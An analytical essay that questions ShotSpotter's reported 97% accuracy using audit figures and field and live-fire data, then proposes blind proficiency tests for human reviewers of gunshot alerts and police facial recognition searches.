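The company behind ShotSpotter reports an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It hired Edgeworth Analytics, a consulting firm, to check these figures, and the firm published *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* in 2022. Edgeworth Analytics is a sister company of Edgeworth Economics, which analyses data for lawsuits. Its staff checked the company's calculations using the company's own records, but did not listen to any recordings or test any reviewers.

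An error enters those records only if the client, usually a police department, notices a possible mistake and reports it. The company then investigates and decides whether it was a mistake. It recognises four kinds:

- an alert for a sound that wasn't gunfire
- real gunfire that the system detected but didn't publish as gunfire
- real gunfire that the system didn't detect
- gunfire that the system placed more than 25 metres from its true location

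The company can also decide that the report was wrong or that the system isn't meant to detect that kind of gunfire, such as shots fired indoors or from very small guns.

Edgeworth Analytics gives the number of alerts for each year but not the number of errors or the formula for accuracy, though its published rates allow a good estimate of the errors. ShotSpotter sent 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021, and weighting each year's accuracy by its number of alerts gives the published total of 97.69%. If accuracy was calculated as a share of all alerts, there were about 15,500 accepted errors of all four kinds. At the audited false positive rate of 0.36%, about 2,400 of them would be false positives.

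The company's figure is the share of alerts that a client reported as false and the company agreed were false, so it is best read as a minimum for the share of alerts that were false. It isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense. Calculating that rate would require the number of sounds that reviewers correctly rejected, which is far larger than the number of alerts.

#### How silence raises the score

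The method counts an alert as correct unless someone complains about it. A hypothetical example with two cities shows how this can affect measured accuracy. It assumes that false alerts are the only errors and that the company accepts every complaint.

| | Careful city | Busy city |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that were not gunfire | 50 | 300 |
| False alerts that police report | 40 | 15 |
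| Accuracy by the company's method | 96% | 98.5% |
| Alerts that really were gunfire | 95% | 70% |

The system works much worse in the busy city but gets a higher score there, because the police rarely report its mistakes.

Max reports that when defence lawyers demanded every notice of a misclassified sound that Chicago had sent the company in 2020, the company produced a list of 27. Chicago was getting well over 30,000 alerts a year at the time, so even if the company had accepted all 27 as errors, the city's accuracy figure would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

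Missed gunfire is just as hard to count. Edgeworth Analytics opens its audit with an estimate, meant to show why cities need ShotSpotter, that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to the police. If that is right, the police would usually not know when the system had missed a shot, and so could not report the error.

#### The check on low-reporting clients

The auditors knew that some clients report fewer errors than others, so they ran two checks. In one, they removed the clients at or below the 5th or 10th percentile for reporting errors. In the other, they assumed these clients had reported as often as the client at that percentile and that every extra report was a real error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time, and the lowest figure they give for any year is 96.65%.

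These checks would catch a few clients that report unusually little, but not widespread under-reporting. If there were ten copies of the busy city, and nine reported 15 false alerts each while the tenth reported none, the company's method would give an overall accuracy of 98.65%. Removing the tenth city, or assuming that it also reported 15, would lower this to 98.5%, even though only 70% of the alerts in each city were gunfire.

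A better check would be to thoroughly investigate a random sample of alerts, whether or not the police had complained about them. Many would remain unresolved, but the accuracy score would no longer depend on which mistakes the police reported.

### The critics and the company's answers

Brendan Max runs the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender's Office, which defends people in Chicago against ShotSpotter evidence, so he isn't neutral, but his main argument doesn't depend on his position. He calls for four kinds of testing: controlled tests while a method is being developed, further controlled tests where it will be used, an independent examination of the software, and large studies of how often the human reviewers make mistakes. According to Max, the company had made only a limited attempt at testing during development and had ignored the other three.

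He also criticises a 2011 efficacy study that the company cites. Its researchers asked police staff in interviews to estimate what percentage of alerts were really gunshots. The answers measure what the staff believed, and the staff had no reliable way to check whether an alert was a gunshot.

*The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022), a paper from Clarkson University, argues that error reports from customers can't replace testing and that ShotSpotter should meet IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking critical systems. The standard is stricter for systems whose failure could kill people, and the paper puts ShotSpotter in that category because armed officers respond to its alerts. For the strictest form of independence under the standard, testers must have had no part in building the system, report to a separate organisation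 and control their own budget. The Edgeworth audit, which the company commissioned, would not meet these requirements.

Murray and Dean work for TestPros and regularly do this kind of testing, so they have a commercial interest in the recommendation. Most of the standard concerns code, and flawless code would be little evidence that a reviewer can tell a firework from a pistol. The most relevant part is acceptance testing, in which testers try the complete system in its working environment with its usual operators, who for ShotSpotter would include the reviewers.

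SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, told a Chicago council committee in 2021 that the company's many years of experience made it unnecessary to test installed systems, according to Max. Tom Chittum, a vice president, told the Associated Press that data from millions of incidents proved that human review "adds value, accuracy and consistency". In a letter to New York's comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) wrote that courts had accepted its evidence in more than 340 cases across 24 states and had repeatedly rejected challenges to its reliability.

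None of this measures accuracy. However long a company has operated, it can learn from its mistakes only if it finds out about them. Judges who admit evidence decide whether a jury may hear it, which they can do without knowing an error rate. Chittum's claim is the most interesting, because millions of reviewed incidents could be very informative if the company knew what had made even a few thousand of the sounds. But the company has not said how it determined what made them.

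### What officers find at the scene

Critics often point out that police rarely find evidence of a shooting after an alert. In Chicago, officers found none after about 90% of alerts in 2020 and early 2021. Matthews and colleagues count 45,620 such alerts out of 50,176, while Max counts 37,274 out of 41,830. Both counts include the same 4,556 alerts where police found evidence, and differ only in how many alerts without evidence they include.

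It is tempting to read this as a false alert rate of 90%, which would be a mistake. If officers never confirm a shooting that didn't happen, then:

share of alerts confirmed = share that were gunfire × chance that officers find evidence of real gunfire

Field data show only the share of alerts that police confirm. If that share is 20%, the records would look the same whether every alert was real and officers found evidence of one shooting in five, or only half were real and officers found evidence of two in five.

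#### The company's reply to New York

The New York City Comptroller's auditors found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in the sampled months.

| Result of the police investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

In its letter, SoundThinking called the report "gravely flawed" and listed reasons why police might find no evidence of a real shooting. Revolvers don't eject cartridge cases, and a gunman firing from a car may drive off with the cases. Some shots hit nobody, and a wounded person may leave before the police arrive. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and many shootings happen at night, when officers can't access privately owned cameras. The police department made similar points. It said that later evidence sometimes confirms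 a shooting, but that the department doesn't track how often this happens.

These are good reasons not to treat unconfirmed alerts as false, but they aren't evidence that the alerts were real, since a firecracker wouldn't leave cartridge cases or witnesses to a shooting either. A confirmed alert can also be false, because the department also counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and the caller may have heard the same firecracker that set off the alert.

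The company also attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts and said that even an untrained person could easily tell they were gunshots. They may well be, but the company chose the recordings, so they show only that some unconfirmed alerts are real, which nobody seriously disputes. A random sample, mixed with recordings of fireworks and judged by independent listeners, would be much more persuasive.

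The June figures put the share of false alerts between 5%, if every unconfirmed alert was real, and 87%, if none was. Even the lower figure is ten times the company's 0.5%, although both are supposed to describe alerts for sounds that weren't gunfire. June comes just before Independence Day, when fireworks are common, and the 5% depends on officers' judgements in one city. Still, one would expect this gap if police often record false alerts without reporting them to the company, or if the company often disagrees with the police.

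The New York City Comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites breaches of the city's purchasing rules and repeats the audit's warning that the company has an incentive to send too many alerts because the contract does not penalize false ones.

#### Durham's twelve-month trial

Durham tried ShotSpotter in three square miles of the city from December 2022 to December 2023. The economists Cook and Soliman compared ShotSpotter's alerts with 911 calls. Cook later gave a talk to SoundThinking's staff, and the company paid his travel costs but no fee.

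| Who reported the gunfire | Confirmed | Unconfirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 73 | 752 | 9% |
| 911 callers only | 113 | 295 | 28% |
| Both | 96 | 118 | 45% |
| All 1,447 notifications | 282 | 1,165 | 19% |

Police confirmed 16% of all ShotSpotter alerts and 34% of all 911 reports. The difference could overstate how much more accurate callers are, because people may be more likely to call when they hear many shots or see someone hurt, and those shootings also leave more evidence.

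The number of shots creates the same difficulty. Alerts for one or two shots made up 60% of all alerts but only 30% of confirmed shootings, and each additional shot raised the chance of confirmation by about 3.4 percentage points. A single bang is probably easier to confuse with a firecracker, but a single shot also leaves at most one cartridge case to find. Cook and Soliman think there were probably some false positives but conclude that they cannot estimate how many.

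Field data are better at revealing misses, because a person with a gunshot wound is strong evidence that someone fired a gun. In Durham, ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of the 52 known incidents in which someone was shot, while 911 callers reported 50. Some of the other 26 took place indoors or in vehicles, where the system isn't meant to work. But eight, with 14 victims in total, were failures of the system or its staff. In four there was no signal, and in one the alert gave the wrong location. In the other three, a reviewer heard the shots and decided they were something else.

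Cook and Soliman don't calculate the reviewers' false negative rate, but those three cases allow a rough estimate. At least 30 of the shootings apparently reached a reviewer: the 26 with alerts, the one located in the wrong place and the three that reviewers rejected. Three in 30 is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

These shootings were in effect a small blind test, because the reviewers were doing their ordinary work and the victims' wounds later confirmed that shots had been fired. But the shootings were not typical. If shootings with victims tend to involve more shots, they are probably easier to recognise than a single shot fired into the air, so reviewers may miss more single shots.

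ShotSpotter sent alerts for 60% of all confirmed shootings in Durham, but the police knew about 73 of those shootings only because of ShotSpotter. Among the 209 confirmed shootings that residents reported, it sent alerts for 96, or 46%.

#### Misses in Manhattan

New York's records allow a second estimate. In Manhattan in 2022, the company sent 1,518 alerts, and police told it about 57 shootings that the sensors had picked up but a reviewer or the software had dismissed. The contract's formula makes these misses look minor because it compares them with all alerts, confirmed or not. It would be fairer to compare them with confirmed alerts, since police could report a dismissed shooting only if they knew it had happened.

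The auditors report that police confirmed 17% and 20% of alerts citywide in the two months of 2022 that they sampled. At similar rates, police would have confirmed roughly 260 to 300 of Manhattan's alerts that year, and the 57 dismissed shootings would be about one in six of the confirmed shootings that the sensors picked up there. This estimate is rough, includes sounds that the software dismissed without a reviewer, and covers the borough where ShotSpotter performed worst.

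Neither city's records can be used to estimate how often reviewers wrongly accept a sound as gunfire. Police learn of a missed shooting when someone turns up with a gunshot wound, but they have no comparable way to learn that a reviewer has mistaken a nail gun for a pistol.

### Tests with known sounds

In a live-fire test, police or researchers fire guns at recorded times and places and check whether the system detects and locates the shots. Max identifies three such tests of ShotSpotter.

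The first test took place in 1997 in Redwood City, California, where the company had installed its first sensors the year before. The second was in 2006. Local police and 911 dispatchers judged the sounds until 2011, when the company began employing its own reviewers, so neither test can show how accurate the present reviewers are. The tests also didn't measure false positives, and the sensors and software have changed since.

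The company's own researchers published the third test in 2021. It measured how well the software detected and located gunfire, but again not false positives. Max objects that the conditions were close to ideal. The testers fired on a quiet autumn night in open car parks and playing fields, among an unusually dense network of sensors. Tall buildings reflect and block sound, and traffic can drown it out, so gunfire would be harder to detect and locate in a busy neighbourhood.

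A test that uses only gunshots can't measure false positives, however realistic its locations are. A reviewer or software program that answers "gunfire" every time would get a perfect score. The test can reveal missed shots, but it can't distinguish a skilled reviewer from one who accepts everything. A reviewer who hears shot after shot from the same car park may also guess that it is a test.

To measure false positives, testers have to include other sounds that the system is likely to confuse with gunfire. Police departments and company witnesses have named many, including firecrackers, backfiring cars, loud mufflers, jackhammers, nail guns and helicopters. The measured error rate can depend heavily on the mix. If reviewers rejected nearly every helicopter but accepted a third of the firecrackers, a test made up mostly of helicopter sounds would greatly understate their error rate in early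 July, when firecrackers are common.

Testers in Virginia came closer to this with SECURES, another gunshot detection system. In Hampton and Newport News, they fired guns and set off fireworks to measure both kinds of error. The US Department of Justice and an outside research centre planned and ran the trial independently of the developer. The testers warned that their results applied only to those two cities, and that records of ordinary police responses couldn't be used to measure accuracy. Those records did suggest that the system was "essentially useless to law enforcement" around New Year's Eve and early July.

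Max also quotes a 2019 paper on Louisville, which reports that in noisy places detection technology can miss up to 9% of gunfire and mistake about 25% of similar sounds, such as popping balloons and clapping hands, for gunshots. These figures suggest that the task is difficult, but they don't measure the error rate of ShotSpotter's reviewers, who can listen to a recording and reject the software's answer.

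#### Do the reviewers improve on the software?

Geoffrey Morrison, a British forensic voice scientist, was one of seven researchers who compared human listeners with a voice recognition system in 2022. Every listener did worse than the system alone. Morrison told the Associated Press that he didn't know whether ShotSpotter's software would do better with or without a reviewer, but that the company should test this.

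Recognising a voice is a different task from recognising a gunshot, so the result isn't conclusive for gunshot review. Without reviewers, the Chicago police would have received sixteen times as many alerts, but this doesn't establish that reviewers are indispensable, because the company could also cut the number of alerts by making the software stricter. A fair test would use the same sounds of known origin to compare the current software with a reviewer, the current software alone, and stricter software alone.

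According to Max, the company had not studied its reviewers' errors by 2023. It also objected to disclosing their identities and qualifications, while forensic laboratories routinely release their examiners' proficiency test records. Reviewers would be easier to test than most forensic examiners because they work on short digital recordings and make many decisions. A tester could add recordings of known origin to their ordinary queue without faking a police file or physical evidence.

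### Chicago's next system

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who is running for re-election and under pressure from the city council, has since announced a trial of gunshot detection in six districts on the South and West Sides, WTTW News reported in October (*Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). On 18 November, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

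The trial could begin early in 2027. It may also include ZeroEyes, software that searches security camera footage for visible guns, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). A camera system makes different errors, such as mistaking a phone or an umbrella for a gun, so the people who check its alerts would need a separate test.

The city could learn far more from the trial by having police fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times in all six districts, without warning the reviewers, than by relying on what officers find at the scene. Relying on officers' findings will probably produce another confirmation rate that both sides can interpret as they like. The city has the most power to insist on the live test before it signs a contract.

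## How a blind test for police reviewers could be built and scored

Police reviewers lack a blind test like the one airport security officers already work under. Officers who check X-ray images of cabin bags almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work provides little evidence of whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.

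### False weapons in airport X-rays

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport. The system placed a false bomb, gun, knife or other banned item at a random position in 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected a threat pressed a button and found out at once whether the item was false. If it was, they checked the bag again without it, and if it wasn't, staff searched the bag. The officers knew the airport tested them this way, but not which bags contained a test.

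The airport also sent people through the checkpoints with real banned items. Officers found 79% of these, a smaller share than of the projected items. Officers who scored well on projected items also did better with real ones, so the scores are a fair guide to who is better at the job, but they overstate how many real weapons officers would find.

One likely reason is that some of the images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 projected images from an airport where officers found 88% of the false items on average. They judged that 34% of the images had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of the images of bags. A police test that pasted a gunshot onto a recording of traffic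 could have the same problem.

The airport scores also leave out false alarms. The system gave Buser and colleagues only the total number of bags officers rejected, many of which contained ordinary problems such as a large bottle of liquid. That would be a serious gap in a police test. Some airports show officers complete, prepared images of checked bags instead of adding weapons to images of passengers' bags, so testers can include harmless bags and count false alarms.

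Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests it takes to tell stronger officers from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. On average, an officer needed 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. It took 214 tests to reach 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the officer, and 481 to reach 0.9.

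The number needed for 0.7 roughly doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, as average scores rose and officers became harder to tell apart. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. A police test would need a steady supply of new, fairly difficult items to keep distinguishing between reviewers.

### Why rare targets get missed

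People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

The most useful experiment for designing a police test took place in a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known answers into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but this raised the share of all mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, and none reported recognising a test. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session that they knew was a study, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

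The sessions differed in two ways. In ordinary work, cancers were rare and the radiologists didn't know which cases were tests. Evans and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate in ordinary work mainly to rarity, arguing that radiologists should be more motivated when they think a patient is real. Whichever explanation is right, an open test with cancer in half the cases would have underestimated the miss rate in ordinary work by more than half.

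#### Rare matches and rare mismatches

In face matching, people make more mistakes on whichever kind of pair is rarer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger that imitated identity checks. People missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up only a tenth. *You shall not pass* reports the same tendency when the rarer kind made up 20% of pairs. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found the tendency in people who check identity cards for a living, though their first experiment included only 24 of them.

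True matches may be rare in a police search. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this on 841 people who were better than average at recognising faces. When only 10% of the pairs of faces were matches, and participants had been told that most pairs showed different people, they found 70% of the matches and wrongly accepted 11% of the mismatches. When half the pairs were matches, and participants had been told so, they found 80% of the matches and wrongly accepted 14% of the mismatches.

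The effect disappeared in another experiment by Davis and colleagues, in which nobody told the participants how common matches were. Davis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no effect. The match rate people expect may therefore matter more than the actual rate. Police reviewers rarely learn whether the right person was on a list, so their expectations could be very inaccurate.

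#### Why the mix changes the score

Becoming more cautious when matches are rare is sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a d-prime of 2, so that same-source pairs look more alike than different-source pairs by two standard deviations on average. To make as few mistakes as possible, the reviewer should set the cut-off for accepting a pair at this distance above the midpoint between the two averages:

cut-off = ln(share of different-source pairs ÷ share of same-source pairs) ÷ d′

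If same-source and different-source pairs are equally common, the logarithm is 0 and the cut-off is at the midpoint. If only 10% of pairs are same-source, the cut-off moves up by ln(9) ÷ 2, or 1.1 standard deviations.

| Same-source pairs | Matches missed | Different-source pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. Real people adjust much less than this, as the experiment by Davis and colleagues shows, but in the same direction. If matches are rare in casework, a test in which half the lists contain the right person will probably overstate reviewers' skill at finding matches and understate their skill at rejecting lookalikes.

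Reviewers in a blind test respond to the mix of their whole queue, so the test items can be mostly different-source as long as they make up a small part of the work. Suppose a unit has 950 real searches, 30% of which have the right person on the list, and the tester adds 50 searches that all lack the right person. The share of searches with the right person on the list falls only to 28.5%, a change reviewers are unlikely to notice.

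### An illustrative test for facial searches

The following design is hypothetical. A tester recruits 400 volunteers and films them with the kinds of camera that produce real probe images, such as shop cameras, doorbells and phones. The tester then chooses frames whose sharpness, lighting and angle match those of images from a sample of the unit's past searches. A few frames should be too poor to search with, because rejecting bad images is part of a reviewer's job.

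Three hundred of the volunteers have no photograph in the gallery. Someone outside the unit has to confirm this, since a volunteer may have an old arrest record. The other 100 each provide an older photograph, which the tester formats like an arrest photograph and stores under an invented name. The software adds this record to the gallery only for that volunteer's test search. If it stayed there, the volunteer could appear on a real candidate list and become a suspect.

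A cooperating detective submits each image with a real case number and a plausible offence, much as Houston's officers do for fingerprints. The software searches the full gallery and ranks the candidates, so the reviewer sees the lookalikes a real search would return.

| Is the volunteer on the list? | Reviewer's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The volunteer | Correct |
| Yes | Somebody else | False match |
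| Yes | Nobody | Missed match |
| No | Anybody | False match |
| No | Nobody | Correct |

If the volunteer's photograph was in the gallery but the software left it off the list, the tester counts the miss against the software, not the reviewer. The tester also records the first reviewer's choice separately from those of the peer reviewers and the supervisor, to see who makes mistakes and who catches them.

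#### Keeping a false lead out of an investigation

Every false match in this test would name a real person who has nothing to do with the invented crime. The case system must therefore withhold the report on any test search, and the detective who requested the search must know not to act on it. After scoring, the tester should delete the name of anyone the reviewer wrongly chose and keep only a record that a false match occurred.

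The hospital study used a similar safeguard. Radiologists learned from the computer that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. A police unit could block the report at the same point but should wait until the end of the round to tell reviewers it was a test, because reviewers who were told immediately would learn what tests look like. Airport officers get immediate feedback, but Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who learns that a suspicious item wasn't a projection may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

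An outside body, such as a university or a forensic laboratory with no connection to the unit, should receive the answers before the first search begins and keep them. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes a precedent in British airports, with an outside contractor creating and managing the false images. Inside the police force, only the cooperating detectives and one administrator need to know which case numbers are tests.

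### An illustrative test for gunshot alerts

The recordings for a gunshot test must seem to come from several sensors that picked up the same bang. The system locates a bang from the small differences in when the sound reaches each sensor, a method that Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021) call multilateration. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second in mild weather, so it reaches sensors 200, 400 and 650 metres from a gun after about 0.58, 1.17 and 1.90 seconds. Recordings from more distant sensors are also fainter and have different echoes. If a tester copied one recording to all three sensors, the timing would not match their distances from the gun and the reviewer might notice.

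Making the sounds in the city itself is much easier. For example, police could fire guns into a bullet trap and set off fireworks at dozens of places within the sensor network, recording the time and place of each. The system would save the audio from every sensor, the arrival times and the calculated location. On later days, the tester would feed these complete sets into the queue, changing only the date and time.

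Each set of recordings has to keep its original location, because the echoes depend on the surrounding streets. The tester should also replay it at a similar hour and in similar weather, so that reviewers don't hear rain on a dry night. There is little background noise to match. According to the NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact and Use Policy* (2026), the audio includes only one second before the bang and one second after it, and at least three sensors must pick up the sound.

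ShotSpotter has released time-stamped recordings and location data from shots that Pittsburgh police fired in December 2018. The recordings could help a tester check that the replay equipment works. But they are public, so reviewers may know them, and they contain only gunshots.

SoundThinking says that gunfire tends to have a steady rhythm and pulses of equal strength, while firecrackers are more irregular and overlap. Using only long, ragged strings of firecrackers would therefore make the test easy. The test should also include single bangs, evenly spaced bangs, and other confusing sounds such as nail guns and backfiring engines. The tester should insert all these sounds before the software classifies them, so that reviewers hear only the ones it would have passed on.

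The software in Chicago used to classify about 2,000 sounds a day as gunfire. If 1% of a queue that size were test sounds, reviewers would complete a test of 100 gunshots and 300 other sounds in about three weeks.

#### Stopping the alert

Police receive a gunshot alert within seconds of the reviewer's decision, so nobody would have time to cancel a test alert by hand. A test alert that reached the police could send armed officers to look for a gunman who doesn't exist. The safest arrangement is to give test sounds no connection to the police. When the reviewer clicks to send the alert, the screen looks normal but the answer goes only to the tester's log. A police dispatcher should still have a list of test times and places in case a test alert gets through.

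Each test takes up to a minute that a reviewer could have spent on a real shooting, so the system should stop inserting tests whenever real sounds are waiting for review.

The gunshot detection company runs the review queue, so its reviewers are harder to test independently than those in a police unit. An outside tester can hold the answers, but the company's engineers could still identify replayed files. The city could guard against this with occasional unannounced live firing, which would go through the sensors like any other sound. If reviewers did much better on replays than on live sounds of similar difficulty, that would suggest someone had identified the replays.

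### How many test items are enough

If a reviewer wrongly accepts a share p of different-source items, the chance of no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a reviewer makes no errors on 30 items, the true error rate could still be about 10%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 300 items without an error, so both designs include 300 items that a reviewer should reject.

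Each mistake raises the number of items needed to support the same claim.

| Wrong acceptances | Items needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

However, a unit shouldn't require a perfect score on 300 items to pass. A reviewer who wrongly accepts only 0.5% of different-source items has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300, and would then fail.

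The test can use fewer same-source items, because nobody expects the miss rate to be close to zero. If reviewers find 70 of 100 matches, the 95% confidence interval for the share they find runs from about 60% to 79%, which is precise enough to show that the unit misses a substantial share of the people it is looking for.

#### Pooling the results

Few facial reviewers could complete 300 blind searches in a reasonable time, but a unit can pool its results. If 20 reviewers each complete 15 different-source searches without a mistake, the 300 results support an average error rate below 1% for the group.

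A perfect pooled score doesn't show that every reviewer is accurate. Suppose that 19 of a unit's 20 reviewers never make a mistake and the other wrongly accepts a face in 10% of searches. That person has a 21% chance of getting through 15 test searches without an error, in which case the pooled score would be perfect. A unit should publish the pooled rate and also keep each reviewer's running total over several years.

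Pooling also requires test items that are reasonably independent. Thirty searches for one volunteer provide much less information than 30 searches for different volunteers, because the same lookalike may appear on every list. Similarly, playing one recording to 30 gunshot reviewers reveals a lot about that sound but little about how reviewers handle others.

#### Training, demographic groups and image quality

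An overall error rate can hide a far higher rate for one group of people or type of image. Testing every combination separately would take too many items, but the same results can be grouped by one factor at a time. Suppose several units pool 1,200 different-source searches, spread evenly over four demographic groups, three levels of image quality and two levels of reviewer training. Each demographic group then has 300 searches, each level of image quality has 400 and each level of training has 600.

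But each of the 24 combinations has only 50 searches. Even with no errors in one of them, such as poor images of older women judged by reviewers with little training, the upper limit on the error rate would be 6%.

Comparing false positive rates between groups also takes many searches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 6%, a tester needs about 370 different-source searches in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" after 40 searches per group is almost no evidence of fairness.

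If a test uses equal numbers of sharp, medium and poor images, its results have to be weighted by the unit's actual mix of images to estimate the error rate in casework. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept a face in 2% of searches with sharp images, 5% with medium ones and 15% with poor ones. The simple average is 7.3%. If 20% of the unit's real images are sharp, 30% are medium and 50% are poor, the rate in casework would be about 9.4%.

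### From error rates to the share of leads that are right

Police and courts mostly want to know how likely a lead is to be right. That depends on both the reviewer and how often the gallery contains the culprit.

Suppose a unit runs 1,000 searches, and the software lists the culprit whenever they are in the gallery. When a list includes the culprit, reviewers pick the right person 70% of the time and a wrong person 10% of the time. When it doesn't, they pick someone 30% of the time.

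| | 500 culprits in the gallery | 200 culprits in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Right leads | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong leads, culprit on the list | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong leads, culprit not on the list | 150 | 240 |
| Share of leads that are right | 64% | 35% |

The reviewers are equally accurate in both columns. A police force that mostly searches for local repeat offenders could therefore get good leads, while another with equally skilled reviewers gets mostly wrong ones because it often searches for visitors or people without records.

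Reviewers who get better at rejecting lookalikes help most when the culprit is often missing from the list. If reviewers in the second column picked someone from only 5% of the lists without the culprit, wrong leads from those lists would fall from 240 to 40, and 70% of all leads would be right.

A unit doesn't normally know how often the culprit is in its gallery, but blind test results would let it make an estimate. In this example, reviewers produce a lead from 80% of lists with the culprit and 30% of lists without. If 45% of all real searches produce a lead, then:

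share with the culprit on the list = (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

About 47% of the unit's leads would then be right. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the test. If the true rate for lists without the culprit were 35% instead of 30%, the culprit would be on only 22% of lists, and about 35% of leads would be right. This is another reason to use hundreds of different-source searches. The test searches also have to be about as difficult as the real ones.

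### What researchers and campaigners have proposed

Two published proposals cover much of this, though neither specifically calls for hiding the tests from reviewers. The Policing Project wants every agency to undergo operational testing and suggests that US federal law direct a body such as NIST to write a common procedure. Until then, it says, states that allow facial recognition should appoint experts to write one or require agencies to hire independent testers. It also thinks a single state or federal agency should run the more expensive simulated tests, because most police departments couldn't afford their own.

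In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, their September 2021 evidence to the UK Parliament, White, Towler and colleagues called for tests of the software and its operators together. They said organisations should run these tests in-house, with images, procedures and tools that represent their own casework, and include regular testing in the budget for the technology. They also recommended using validated face identification tests to choose operators and monitor them over time.

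The proposals differ on who should do the testing. A unit's own staff know what a normal request looks like, and an outsider would struggle to imitate one. But managers who make the test, hold the answers and mark the results have an interest in a good score. A sensible compromise is for in-house staff to help build the cases while an independent body chooses which ones to use, holds the answers and publishes the results.

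### Objections and replies

#### Cost

Houston spends a little over an hour making each blind case, so 400 cases would take about 500 hours, or roughly a quarter of one employee's year. Facial recognition tests would probably take longer to make because they require filming, and reviewers would need time to do the searches. Running 400 tests would add only about 1.5% to the searches New York's police do in a year. Police forces could share volunteers and recordings.

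A force such as Detroit's, with nine searches in a year, has too few real cases to hide blind tests among. Even at one test a month, tests would outnumber real searches, and reviewers would soon suspect every request. Such a force should use open tests or send its searches to a larger unit that tests its reviewers blind.

#### Deceiving staff

Reviewers may resent secret testing and come to distrust their managers, but only the timing of the tests has to be secret. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study gave written consent, and the airport officers knew about the projected images. A police force can likewise announce the programme, explain how it will use the scores and negotiate the rules with staff beforehand.

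Fairness also depends on what happens after a mistake. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their test scores. If police did this after a dozen tests, the rewards and penalties would mostly reflect luck. Early results should lead to feedback and further testing, with serious consequences only for a pattern that chance can't plausibly explain.

Managers also shouldn't promise that the tests themselves will make reviewers more accurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases was no better at catching cancers than having a second person screen the images.

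#### Privacy

Volunteers can agree to specific uses of their photographs and a date for deleting them, but the people already in the police gallery don't get that choice. A test search shows a reviewer their photographs for a crime that never happened, and some will become false matches. Keeping their names out of every case file limits the harm, but the search still intrudes on their privacy.

A tester could avoid searching the real gallery by building a separate one from volunteers' photos, but it would be too small to contain many convincing lookalikes. Synthetic faces might eventually fill such a gallery, if researchers can show that reviewers' scores on them predict their scores on real faces. Until then, a limited number of searches in the real gallery seems justified, because the people in it are also the ones a careless reviewer puts at risk. Gunshot tests raise fewer privacy concerns,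 since the tester makes the recordings and can discard any that contain voices.

#### Gaming

Reviewers who suspect a test may take extra care or simply reject every candidate. Scoring items with a true match as well as items without one exposes blanket rejection, which would produce a 100% miss rate. Extra care is harder to detect, but the tester can ask reviewers to report suspected tests, as Houston does, and compare how long they spend on test searches and real ones.

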